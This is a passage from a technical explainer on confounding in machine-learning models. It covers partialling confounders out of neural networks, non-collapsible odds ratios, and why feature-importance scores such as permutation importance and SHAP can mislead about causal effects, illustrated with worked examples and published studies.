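By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, this amounts to partialling Z out of the features and the outcome before estimating the weights, rather than removing it from the predictions after the weights are biased. For a new scan, the analyst computes a prediction at every age in the training data and averages the results, so that all scans get the same mix of ages.

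If age is an extra input and everything is trained together, a large network can still reproduce the effect of age on the training cases from the images alone. Many different splits between f and h then fit equally well, and training doesn't determine which one results. Statisticians call this concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of highly correlated features in a regression.

Refitting only the last layer reduces this problem but can't remove it when X and Z are strongly dependent. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that

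squared error in f ≤ squared error in E[Y|X, Z] / (1 − ρ²),

where both errors are averages. A model that predicts well therefore also estimates f well if ρ is small. With ρ = 0.9, the error in f can be about 5 times as large as the prediction error, and with ρ = 0.99 about 50 times. At ρ = 1 no amount of data will separate the two effects. Sex in chest X-rays is close to this case, since Sharma could read it from the networks' features with an AUC above 0.99.

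The method also requires Z to be in the data and measured well. When Pfeuffer and colleagues mixed noise into Z, the bias settled between the levels they got from controlling for a clean Z and from not controlling for Z at all, and more data didn't reduce it. The two effects also have to be additive, and the model for h has to be flexible enough, as the wave-shaped example showed. They proved that the estimates of the last layer's weights converge for a given network, but this doesn't guarantee that a network trained without Z has learned features from which the true f can be built.

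### A test on brain scans

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method by training networks to predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had 14,617 scans for training and 4,505 for testing. They resampled the participants so that sex was a genuine signal and age was a confounder whose strength they controlled. In the confounded version, the log odds of high consumption fell by 2 for roughly each standard deviation increase in age. Each network trained on 5,000 resampled scans, and the test scans had no built-in link between age and drinking.

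A standard network had an AUC of 0.702 when trained on data without the age effect and 0.614 when trained on the confounded data. The table shows how much of this loss each method recovered, averaged over five runs.

| Method, trained on confounded data | AUC | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No control for age | 0.614 | – |
| Age as an extra input to the network | 0.612 | none |
| Age regressed out of the predictions | 0.614 | none |
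| Age regressed out of the features, last layer refitted | 0.624 | 11% |
| Age linearly erased from the features, last layer refitted | 0.642 | 32% |
| Last layer refitted on samples balanced by age group | 0.672 | 66% |
| Last layer refitted with age as a control, same data for both steps | 0.635 | 24% |
| The same, with separate data for each step | 0.666 | 59% |
| The same, with cross-fitting in three parts | 0.686 | 82% |

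The results support the theory on the main point. Methods that remove age after training recovered at most a third of the loss, and adding age as an input recovered none of it. The best alternative is less clear. With a single split of the data, using age as a control did slightly worse than refitting on balanced samples (0.666 against 0.672), so the full method's lead depends on cross-fitting. Part of that lead may come from averaging three networks, since the same ensemble also beat the standard network on data without confounding (0.710 against 0.702). However, balancing becomes impractical with many confounders or a continuous outcome, because it requires enough cases in every combination of groups.

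The test was also favourable in that the researchers knew the confounder and had measured it accurately. If an unrecorded cause of heavy drinking also showed up in brain scans, it would bias all nine rows.

### Logistic regression and the odds ratio

Omitting a variable that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the treatment usually changes the treatment's coefficient in a logistic regression, but not in a linear one. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, logit P = log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the outcome.

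Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get a drug (X = 1). Half of them are mild cases (U = 2) and half severe cases (U = −2), and the log odds of recovery are

logit P = X + U.

| Patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug | Difference | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 1 |
| Severe cases | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points | 1 |
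| Everyone | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 points | 0.45 |

With severity in the model, the drug's coefficient is 1. Without it, the coefficient is log(0.611/0.389) − log(0.5/0.5), or about 0.45. The coefficient shrinks even though the drug is equally common among mild and severe cases, which makes δ zero. The difference in recovery rates behaves as it would in a linear model. Without severity, it is 11.1 percentage points, the average of the 7.2 and 15.0 points within the two severity groups.

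The coefficient shrinks because the relationship between log odds and probability is curved. One unit of log odds would take a patient from 50% to 73%, but all the patients start near the top or bottom of the scale, where the same unit changes the probability much less. The average gain is 11 points, and a gain of 11 points from 50% is only 0.45 units. The coefficient shrinks more as the gap between the groups widens. Without severity in the model, it would be 0.80 with U = ±1 and 0.08 with U = ±4. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example where the odds ratio, the factor by which treatment multiplies the odds, is 10 for every individual but about 1.6 for the whole population. The paper attributes this to the curve that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

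Statisticians call a measure non-collapsible if it can have the same value in every group and a different value in the groups combined. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) distinguishes this from confounding, which the coin toss rules out here. If everybody got the drug, 61.1% would recover, and if nobody did, 50% would, so 0.45 is the drug's true effect on the log odds of recovery in the population. The coefficient of 1 is also a true effect, for a patient whose severity is known. Some statisticians call 0.45 biased, but Greenland and colleagues argue that it is biased only if someone takes it for the effect on an individual.

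Confounding can also be present when adjustment leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In another of their examples, treatment raises the chance of a response from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another, which is an odds ratio of 2.67 in both. The first group makes up half of the treated people but only 40% of the untreated, so group membership confounds the comparison. The odds ratio for everyone together is still 2.67, so an analyst who checked for confounding by seeing whether adjustment changes the odds ratio would find none. But the treatment's true effect on the treated population is an odds ratio of 2.25, and the observed difference in response rates is 24 percentage points instead of the true 20.

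When both problems are present, the table of signs from the previous section is unreliable. Suppose mild cases make up 55% of the patients who get the drug and 45% of those who don't. Mild cases recover more often and get the drug more often, so the table predicts that omitting severity will make the coefficient too high. But the coefficient without severity is 0.75, still below 1, while the difference in recovery rates is 18 points, above the true 11. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about drinking and smoking. A taste for risk may lead people to do both, but omitting it from a logit model can still lower the coefficient for drinking.

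For the same reason, logistic coefficients from models with different features are not directly comparable. Mood's *Logistic Regression* extends this warning to comparisons between groups, samples and periods, because the amount of unmeasured variation can differ between them. To avoid the problem of non-collapsibility, an analyst can use the fitted model to predict each person's probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, then compare the two averages. Any confounding by variables missing from the model remains.

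## What feature-importance measures compute and how an omission changes them

Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no short list of coefficients to interpret, so analysts usually rank features by an importance score. The common scores measure different things, but they all describe a fitted model. An omitted variable that distorts the model therefore also distorts the scores, sometimes by more than it would distort a coefficient.

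### The standard measures

In the formulas below, f is the fitted model, X is one feature and W stands for all the others.

The standardised coefficient of a linear model is β × SD(X)/SD(Y), where SD is the standard deviation. It gives the change in the prediction, in standard deviations of Y, when X rises by one standard deviation and W stays the same. The rescaling makes a coefficient per year comparable with a coefficient per dollar.

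Split gain applies to models built from decision trees. A tree divides the cases repeatedly, each time by whether one feature is above some threshold, and predicts the average outcome of the group in which a case ends up. Splitting n cases into groups of n₁ and n₂, with average outcomes a₁ and a₂, lowers the sum of squared errors by

(n₁ × n₂ / n) × (a₁ − a₂)².

A feature's gain is the total reduction in training loss from every split that uses it, across all the trees. Some of that reduction may come from fitting noise.

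For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the values of X among the cases, leaves everything else alone and measures how much the error of the same model rises. With X′ for the shuffled feature, it is

E[(Y − f(X′, W))²] − E[(Y − f(X, W))²].

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the two errors instead of subtracting them and calls the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on X, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling X doubles the error.

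Another option is to drop X and train a new model, f₀, on the remaining features. The importance of X is then

E[(Y − f₀(W))²] − E[(Y − f(X, W))²].

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance measures how much accuracy would be lost if nobody had recorded feature X. It has this meaning because the model is refitted without X and can use other features that carry the same information.

Partial dependence is a curve, not a score. It gives the average prediction when the analyst sets X to the same value x for every case and leaves W as it is:

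PD(x) = E[f(x, W)].

The back-door formula has the same form, but the curve is a causal effect only if W is a sufficient set of controls and f is accurate.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose someone learns a case's features one at a time. The expected prediction starts at the average for all cases and ends at f's prediction for this one. A feature's Shapley value is the change when that feature becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and there are p features in total, the value for X is

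φ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and X) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The values for one case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. To rank features for the whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values over many cases.

SHAP has two versions, which treat the unknown features differently. The marginal version fills them in with values from the whole data set, regardless of the known features. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known ones, so v(S) is the expected output of the model f given the features in S. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP by the conditional version but suggests simplifying the computation by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal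 version.

### How the bias enters the scores

In a linear model, these measures reduce to simple expressions in the coefficient. Let f = c + βX + θW, and let r = Y − f be the residual. Shuffling X changes the prediction by β(X′ − X), so the permutation importance is

E[(r − β(X′ − X))²] − E[r²] = β² E[(X′ − X)²] − 2β E[r(X′ − X)]

= 2β² Var(X).

The last term in the first line is zero because a least-squares residual is uncorrelated with X and unrelated to the shuffled copy, X′. X and X′ are independent with the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of X. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves more generally that if the best model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its curve.

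The SHAP value is simpler still. When X becomes known, its actual value x replaces its average E[X] in the prediction. This changes the prediction by β(x − E[X]), whichever features are already known, so the average over all orders is also

φ = β(x − E[X]).

In the conditional version this requires independent features, because otherwise learning X would also change what one expects of W.

With independent features, partial dependence is a straight line with slope β. Dropping X and refitting raises the error by β² Var(X), half the permutation importance. The refitted model in effect uses the average of X for everyone, while the original model with shuffled data uses wrong values of X, which raises the error more.

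Leaving out a variable U changes the coefficient β to β + γδ, where γδ is the omitted-variable bias. The SHAP value becomes (β + γδ)(x − E[X]), which is linear in the bias, and the permutation importance becomes 2(β + γδ)² Var(X), which depends on the square of the biased coefficient.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose

Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 3U + e,

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and all the variables are normal with variance 1. U is a confounder and has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, so it equals 0.8X₁ plus noise. It is unrelated to X₂. (If X₁ caused U instead, U would be a mediator, and X₁ would have a total effect of 3.4.) Without U, the coefficient of X₁ is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 and the coefficient of X₂ is still 2.

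| Measure | X₁, short model | X₂, short model | X₁, long model | X₂, long model | U, long model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 23.1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Drop and refit | 11.6 | 4 | 0.36 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Marginal SHAP, if X₁ = X₂ = U = 1 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional SHAP, same case | 3.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |

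Every measure ranks X₁ above X₂ in the short model and below it in the long one. Someone who used the short model to decide which feature to raise by one unit would choose X₁ and gain 1, but raising X₂ would have gained 2. In the short model, the coefficient of X₁ is 3.4 times the correct value, and its permutation importance is more than 11 times the correct value. The scores for X₂ are correct, but many charts show importances as shares of the total, and there X₂ would have 26% instead of the 80% that the true effects would give it.

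Squaring also removes the coefficient's sign. If the effect of U were −2.5, the short coefficient of X₁ would be 1 − 2 = −1. Its permutation importance would be 2, the same as the true effect implies, even though the model has the sign of the effect wrong. If the effect of U were −1.25, the coefficient and the importance would both be zero, and X₁ would look irrelevant.

The long model's columns also show that the measures can disagree even when no variable is omitted. U ranks first by permutation importance but behind X₂ by dropping and refitting, because the refitted model can partly replace U with X₁.

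Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show how a feature's importance changes in real credit data as more features become available. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its importance for predicting default was clearly positive. Once they added other features, the confidence interval for its importance included zero. An external risk score stayed important throughout. The causal effects here are unknown, but someone who had recorded only the first feature would have reported it as a major risk factor.

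### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional versions of a measure can rank them differently. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict bike rentals from temperature, "feels-like" temperature and humidity. The two temperatures had a correlation of 0.992. The table shows how much the average absolute error rose when they shuffled each feature freely, and when they shuffled it while preserving its relationship with the other features.

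| Feature | Shuffled freely | Shuffled conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 729 | 285 |
| Feels-like temperature | 689 | 266 |
| Humidity | 578 | 597 |

Humidity moves from last place to first, although the model and the data are the same. The free version measures how much the model uses a feature, while the conditional version measures how much information the feature adds to the others. Free shuffling also creates impossible days, such as a hot day that feels freezing. The training data contained no days like these, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

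Conditional Shapley values have the opposite problem, because they can be large for a feature the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of death within five years to age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then computed Shapley values for these features and for body mass index, which was not in the model. Its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index helps predict the other features, especially waist size.

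*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives an example in which one feature fully determines the outcome and a second has no effect but has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. Conditional Shapley values divide the explained variance between the two by averaging what each feature adds over the two orders in which they can be introduced. The second feature explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so it gets 18% of the importance despite having no effect. The paper proposes a minimum requirement for importance scores, which is that a score should be zero exactly when a feature carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. Permuting the feature in an ideal model meets this requirement, as does dropping it and refitting, but conditional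 Shapley values do not.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the purpose. Using a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, so that ranking is the better guide for an applicant who wants a different answer from this model, though following it wouldn't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

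Another test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model had used only some genes from each correlated group.

### Regularisation

That model was a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Penalties like this are a form of regularisation, which simplifies a model so that it predicts new cases better. These penalties can change a feature ranking even when no variable is missing.

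Suppose two thermometers give almost identical readings with variance 1, and an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of temperature. A model can put the whole coefficient of 2 on one thermometer or split it between them, and its predictions will hardly differ. The lasso penalty is the same for coefficients of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so the split depends on chance differences in the sample, and the lasso often keeps one thermometer and drops the other. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 4 for coefficients of 2 and 0 but 2 for 1 and 1, so it divides the coefficient evenly. Ignoring the shrinkage that both penalties cause, the thermometers' permutation importances are 8 and 0 with the lasso and 2 and 2 with ridge. An unrelated feature with an importance of 4.5 would rank second with the lasso and first with ridge.

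Shuffling both thermometers together avoids this problem. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) extends the variance formula to groups of features, and here the pair's importance is 8 however the model divides the coefficient between them. The analyst has to decide which features belong together, which is harder when hundreds of them are moderately correlated.

Tree ensembles have a similar problem. Once a tree has split on one thermometer, splitting on the other adds little gain, so most of the gain goes to whichever the tree used first. Random forests spread the gain more evenly because each split can use only a random selection of the features.

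Correlation between features can change their importance ranking even when the model is fitted without a penalty. Gregorutti and colleagues work out the case of two standardised features that have the same correlation τ with the outcome and a correlation c with each other. Each has a coefficient of τ/(1 + c) and so a permutation importance of 2τ²/(1 + c)². With τ = 0.6, the importance is 0.72 if c = 0 but only 0.20 if c = 0.9. A third, independent feature whose correlation with the outcome is 0.5 has an importance of 0.5, so it ranks first when c is above 0.2, even though it is the weakest predictor of the three on its own.

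### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many models can predict about equally well while using different features, as in the thermometer example. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

A model that predicts well can still depend on features unrelated to the outcome. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated data that included two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. Their linear model explained 99.7% of the variation in new cases, yet it included 0.36 times one of these features minus 0.36 times the other. These two terms nearly cancel in the original data, but not when either feature is shuffled, so both features had positive permutation importance.

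Fisher and colleagues respond by reporting a range instead of a single score. They take every model of a chosen type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model, and find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature within this set. They call this range "model class reliance". A low upper end means that no good model of this type needs the feature much, while a high lower end means that every good model depends on it. The range for either thermometer starts at no reliance, because a good model can use the other one. The range depends on the chosen ε and type of model, and Fisher and colleagues leave open how to calculate it for neural networks.

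Donnelly and colleagues extend the idea to omitted variables. For each fixed value of the omitted variables U, the true relationship is a function of the observed features alone. The analyst assumes an upper limit on the error of all these functions, which places them in the set of observed-feature models with errors below that limit. The range of importances over that set, after corrections for sampling error and for the unknown distribution of U, gives bounds on the true importances. The limit cannot be estimated from the data, so the analyst must choose it based on a belief about how much of the relevant information the observed features contain.

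The limit can also make the bounds very wide. In the example with X₁ and X₂, holding U one standard deviation from its mean gives a function with an average squared error of 19, compared with 19.8 for predicting the mean outcome for everyone. A limit high enough to include that function would also admit linear models with any coefficient for X₁ from about −0.4 to 7.2, a range that includes both zero and the true effect of 1.

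When models disagree about which features are important, the disagreement can be mistaken for a finding about the world. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) is named for the mistake of taking a model optimised for prediction as an explanation without considering what the optimisation sacrifices. One of its examples is a 2021 preprint by Sanchis-Segura and colleagues, who trained five kinds of model to tell men's brains from women's using the volumes of brain regions. The models were 86–90% accurate and gave similar scores to the same people, but the importance of individual regions varied substantially between them. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues took this variation as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice replies that accurate models can be expected to disagree in this way whether or not such types exist, so the disagreement is not evidence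 for either view. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues partly revised their analysis in the published version.

He adds that a feature can rank highly merely because it was measured with less error than the others. If an analyst replaced a rough survey question with an exact record, the feature might rise in the ranking even though its effect on the outcome had not changed.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

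The permutation importance of 23.1 for X₁ in the short model means that shuffling X₁ would raise the model's error by 23.1. It also correctly indicates that X₁ is very useful for predicting Y when U is unknown. It is wrong only if read as the effect of changing X₁.

A model's importance scores describe the data only if the model is accurate. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in an estimated importance depends on how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Better models and more data can therefore make the second claim more accurate, but they would leave the third as wrong as before. Documentation for importance software increasingly acknowledges this limit. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, includes a warning that an importance score does not imply a causal effect.

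Importance scores are useful for the many practical questions that are only about the model. An unexpected ranking can expose a bug, such as a column in the wrong units or a missing-value code that the model treats as a number. A feature that dominates the ranking may be a sign of leakage, where the training data contain information that won't be available when the prediction is due. If a model of subscription renewals depends mostly on a field called "reason for cancelling", the field was probably filled in after customers left. A low score is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because two features that leak the same information can both score low if the analyst drops them one at a time.

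Importance scores can also help people decide what to measure. If a model refitted without a blood test is just as accurate, a clinic doesn't need to pay for the test for the prediction. After a model goes into use, a change in its SHAP values can indicate that the incoming cases have changed, even before any outcomes are known. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops this use.

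Another use is to check whether a model relies on a feature it should not use. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the formula, so they fitted flexible models to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still reproducing the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did. It is about how COMPAS computes its scores, so it would hold even if the criminal records behind them were missing important causes of reoffending.

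## Why an importance ranking does not reveal causal structure

In the example where the ranking reversed, adding U to the model made the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ equal to their true effects. This worked because the example assumed that U and both features cause Y and that neither feature affects anything else in the model. Someone with only the data could not have learned this causal structure from the importance scores. Even when no variable is missing, different causal structures can produce the same data and therefore the same ranking.

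### One data set, several causal graphs

An importance ranking comes from a data set and a model fitted to data. With unlimited data and a fixed algorithm, the ranking therefore depends only on the observed distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. But different causal graphs can produce the same distribution. When they do, any given importance measure produces the same scores whichever graph is true, so the scores cannot identify the true graph.

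For example, let X and Y be normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. At least three causal graphs can produce these variables. In the table, U is a hidden common cause. U and the noise terms e, e₁ and e₂ are also normal with variance 1.

| Causal graph | How the data arise | Permutation importance of X | SHAP value when X = 1 | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
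| X → Y | Y = 0.6X + 0.8e | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y → X | X = 0.6Y + 0.8e | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0 |
| X ← U → Y | X = √0.6 U + √0.4 e₁, Y = √0.6 U + √0.4 e₂ | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best prediction of Y is 0.6X in all three cases. The means, variances and correlation determine the joint distribution here, so no other statistic can distinguish the graphs either.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example in which the outcome causes the feature. Suppose the hours a student spends studying affect the student's grade. A teacher can use grades in a regression to estimate how long each student studied. Grade would be a very important feature in that model, but giving a student a few extra points would not change the hours already spent studying.

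Such cases are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) concludes that answering questions about interventions requires information from the level of interventions or above. An experiment can supply that information. If somebody had set X at random, only the first graph in the table could explain the correlation. But we would need to know how the data were produced, because the columns for X and Y would look the same whether or not X had been randomized.

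### When every variable is in the data

A hidden common cause is only one of the three possibilities in the table, so measuring every relevant variable would not solve the problem. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) describe a system with no hidden common causes in which a feature that does not affect the outcome gets the highest score. Three independent variables each affect both the outcome and a fourth feature, S, as three pollutants might affect both asthma and eye irritation. Ma and Tourani refit a linear regression for every subset of the features and use Shapley values to divide up R². Each of the three causes gets 0.165 and S gets 0.255.

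S does well because it summarises all three causes. By itself it explains 9/16 of the variation in the outcome, while each cause alone explains only 1/4. If importance were measured by dropping S and refitting the model, S would score zero, because it adds nothing once all three causes are in the model.

That remedy fails in an example by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is

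G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + e,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (say, in grams), Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and e is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulated population 15% have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and it is independent of diabetes.

The causal graph is C → G ← Y, so glucose is a collider. There are no hidden common causes, and neither feature has any effect on diabetes. To see what the best model does with them, let R = G − 0.4C, the reading with the breakfast's contribution subtracted. R averages 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of diabetes are

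log(0.15/0.85) + [(R − 85)² − (R − 125)²] / 200 = 0.4R − 43.7

= 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7.

The best possible model is therefore a logistic regression in which carbohydrate has a negative coefficient. Carbohydrate improves the prediction only by indicating how much of the glucose came from breakfast.

A patient with a reading of 135 has a 37% chance of diabetes, based on the reading alone. If the patient ate only 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the chance rises to 99.9%, because readings after that meal average 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. If the patient ate 100 grams, the averages are 125 and 165, and the chance falls to 0.3% because the large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading.

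The conditional Shapley value of C averages its contributions when it is added before glucose and after glucose. If C is added first, it contributes nothing, because breakfast and diabetes are independent. If it is added after glucose, a breakfast of 100 grams lowers the predicted risk from 37% to 0.3%. The average is −18.3 percentage points, and for a breakfast of 20 grams it is +31.5 points. Marginal SHAP values follow the same pattern. On the log-odds scale they are −0.16(C − 60), which is negative for any breakfast above the average of 60 grams. Someone who read these values as effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

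Statisticians call C a suppressor because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature, although C alone has no link to the outcome. Shuffling C, or dropping it and refitting, would make the predictions worse, so those measures also give it a positive importance. These importances correctly describe prediction, since a doctor should take the breakfast into account when interpreting the glucose reading. The error comes from adding the collider, the glucose reading, to the model, as with fame in the Hollywood example. In a model with carbohydrate alone, its coefficient would be zero.

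The sign can also be wrong for a genuine cause. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. The other features are blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar, and BMI and diabetes each raise both. An average blood sugar of about 21 on the simulation's scale is typical of both a diabetic patient with a BMI of 25 and a healthy patient with a BMI of 40. At that reading, a high BMI is evidence against diabetes, so high BMI gets mostly negative Shapley values.

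Martin and Haufe also used measurements of eight signalling proteins in cells, with a published causal graph, to predict the level of the protein PKA. Taken alone, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative. The protein P38 also got negative values in many cells where its level was high. Both proteins are connected to PKA through colliders. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true effects. Martin and Haufe also fitted a causal model to the data using the published graph and computed the scores on cases generated by that model, so the comparison assumes the graph is correct.

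### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

The formula for partial dependence has the same form as the back-door formula. Zhao and Hastie argue that analysts can therefore sometimes use partial dependence to extract causal effects from a black-box model, if they know enough about the subject to judge whether the other features satisfy the back-door criterion.

Zhao and Hastie try this on data about house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features block every back-door path. With three different algorithms, predicted prices hardly change until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they drop. Zhao and Hastie say that their causal assumptions are subjective judgements, and they leave open whether the drop is an effect of pollution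 or of remaining confounding.

A model's curves can show a causal effect for one feature but not for another. Zhao and Hastie also modelled the fuel economy of 398 cars. They assume that the other features, such as weight and horsepower, determine acceleration, so the curve for acceleration can show its total effect, which appears to be small. Country of origin, by contrast, affects the other features. American cars in the data had engines more than twice as large as those of European and Japanese cars, and holding engine size fixed leaves out the part of origin's effect that comes through engine size. Japanese cars had much better fuel economy on average, but most of that advantage disappeared in the model's curves.

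*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that, in general, partial dependence shows a natural direct effect on the prediction, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had before the change. Every curve in a model can show a total effect only if no feature affects another and the outcome affects no feature. The first condition is necessary because the back-door criterion excludes controls that the treatment affects. The second is necessary because an arrow from Y to X is itself a back-door path, and there is no variable on it that could block it. The breakfast example violates both conditions, since glucose depends on carbohydrate, which is another feature, and on diabetes, which is the outcome.

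Even a correct total effect includes the effects of whatever people currently do in response to the feature. Zhao and Hastie describe a pneumonia study in which a model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospital policy sent these patients straight to intensive care, where better care lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to send them home would take away the care that kept their death rate low.

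A predictive model can sometimes yield a causal effect, as Zhao and Hastie argue, but the analyst needs a causal graph to know which curves to trust, and the fitted model does not provide one. Zhao and Hastie recommend treating the curves as a source of hypotheses for a more carefully designed study.

### Learning the graph from data

The argument from identical distributions does not apply to the many pairs of graphs that produce different distributions. Causal discovery algorithms use these differences to infer parts of the graph from data.

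An algorithm could identify glucose as a collider from the breakfast data without any medical knowledge. Carbohydrate intake (C) is independent of diabetes (Y) in the whole population, but not among people with the same glucose reading (G). The graphs C → G → Y, C ← G ← Y and C ← G → Y would all produce the opposite pattern, an association overall that disappears once glucose is fixed. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel exactly, only C → G ← Y fits.

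Ma and Tourani prove that, if every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, a feature that adds no predictive information to at least one set of other features is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the outcome. Carbohydrate adds nothing when no other feature is known, so it cannot be directly connected to diabetes. The Shapley value averages this zero with the contribution that carbohydrate makes once glucose is known, so an importance ranking does not show the zero. Even the separate contributions would not distinguish a direct cause from a direct effect, because both add information to every set of other features.

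Buijsman explains in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that independence tests can at best narrow the causal graph down to an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. With only two correlated variables, they cannot determine the direction of the arrow. The tests can also fail, since no test of conditional independence is valid for every kind of distribution.

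Stronger assumptions can sometimes settle the direction of causation. One approach assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose X and e are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and Y = X + e. Regressing Y on X leaves a remainder of e, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and a remainder of (X − e)/2. This remainder is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. The remainder is independent of the predictor only when the regression follows the true direction. With normal variables it is independent in both directions, so the correlation of 0.6 could not settle the direction.

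Martin and Haufe used an algorithm of this type, DirectLiNGAM, on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems of nine variables. For each system, they looked at how one feature's coefficient changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature was mainly a collider, adding it to the regression usually changed the coefficient considerably, but using the discovered graph to simulate setting that feature from outside left the coefficient about the same. However, the data suited the algorithm because Martin and Haufe had generated them with linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes.

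Other algorithms search for the graph that best fits the data. They always return a complete graph, but Buijsman warns that it may be wrong. In one test of a neural-network method, 100 runs on the same data found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. A false arrow appeared in 95 runs. The method still did better than many of its competitors.

Causal discovery therefore only partly answers the argument. Some data sets contain evidence about the direction of causes, but extracting it requires a separate analysis and assumptions about noise or hidden variables that the data can't fully confirm.

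### Scoring one feature at a time

Another way to avoid colliders is to score each feature alone, without holding any others fixed. The score is E[Y|X] − E[Y], the change in the expected outcome when only X becomes known. A feature that is independent of the outcome always scores zero, so in the breakfast example carbohydrate correctly scores zero and high BMI correctly gets a positive score.

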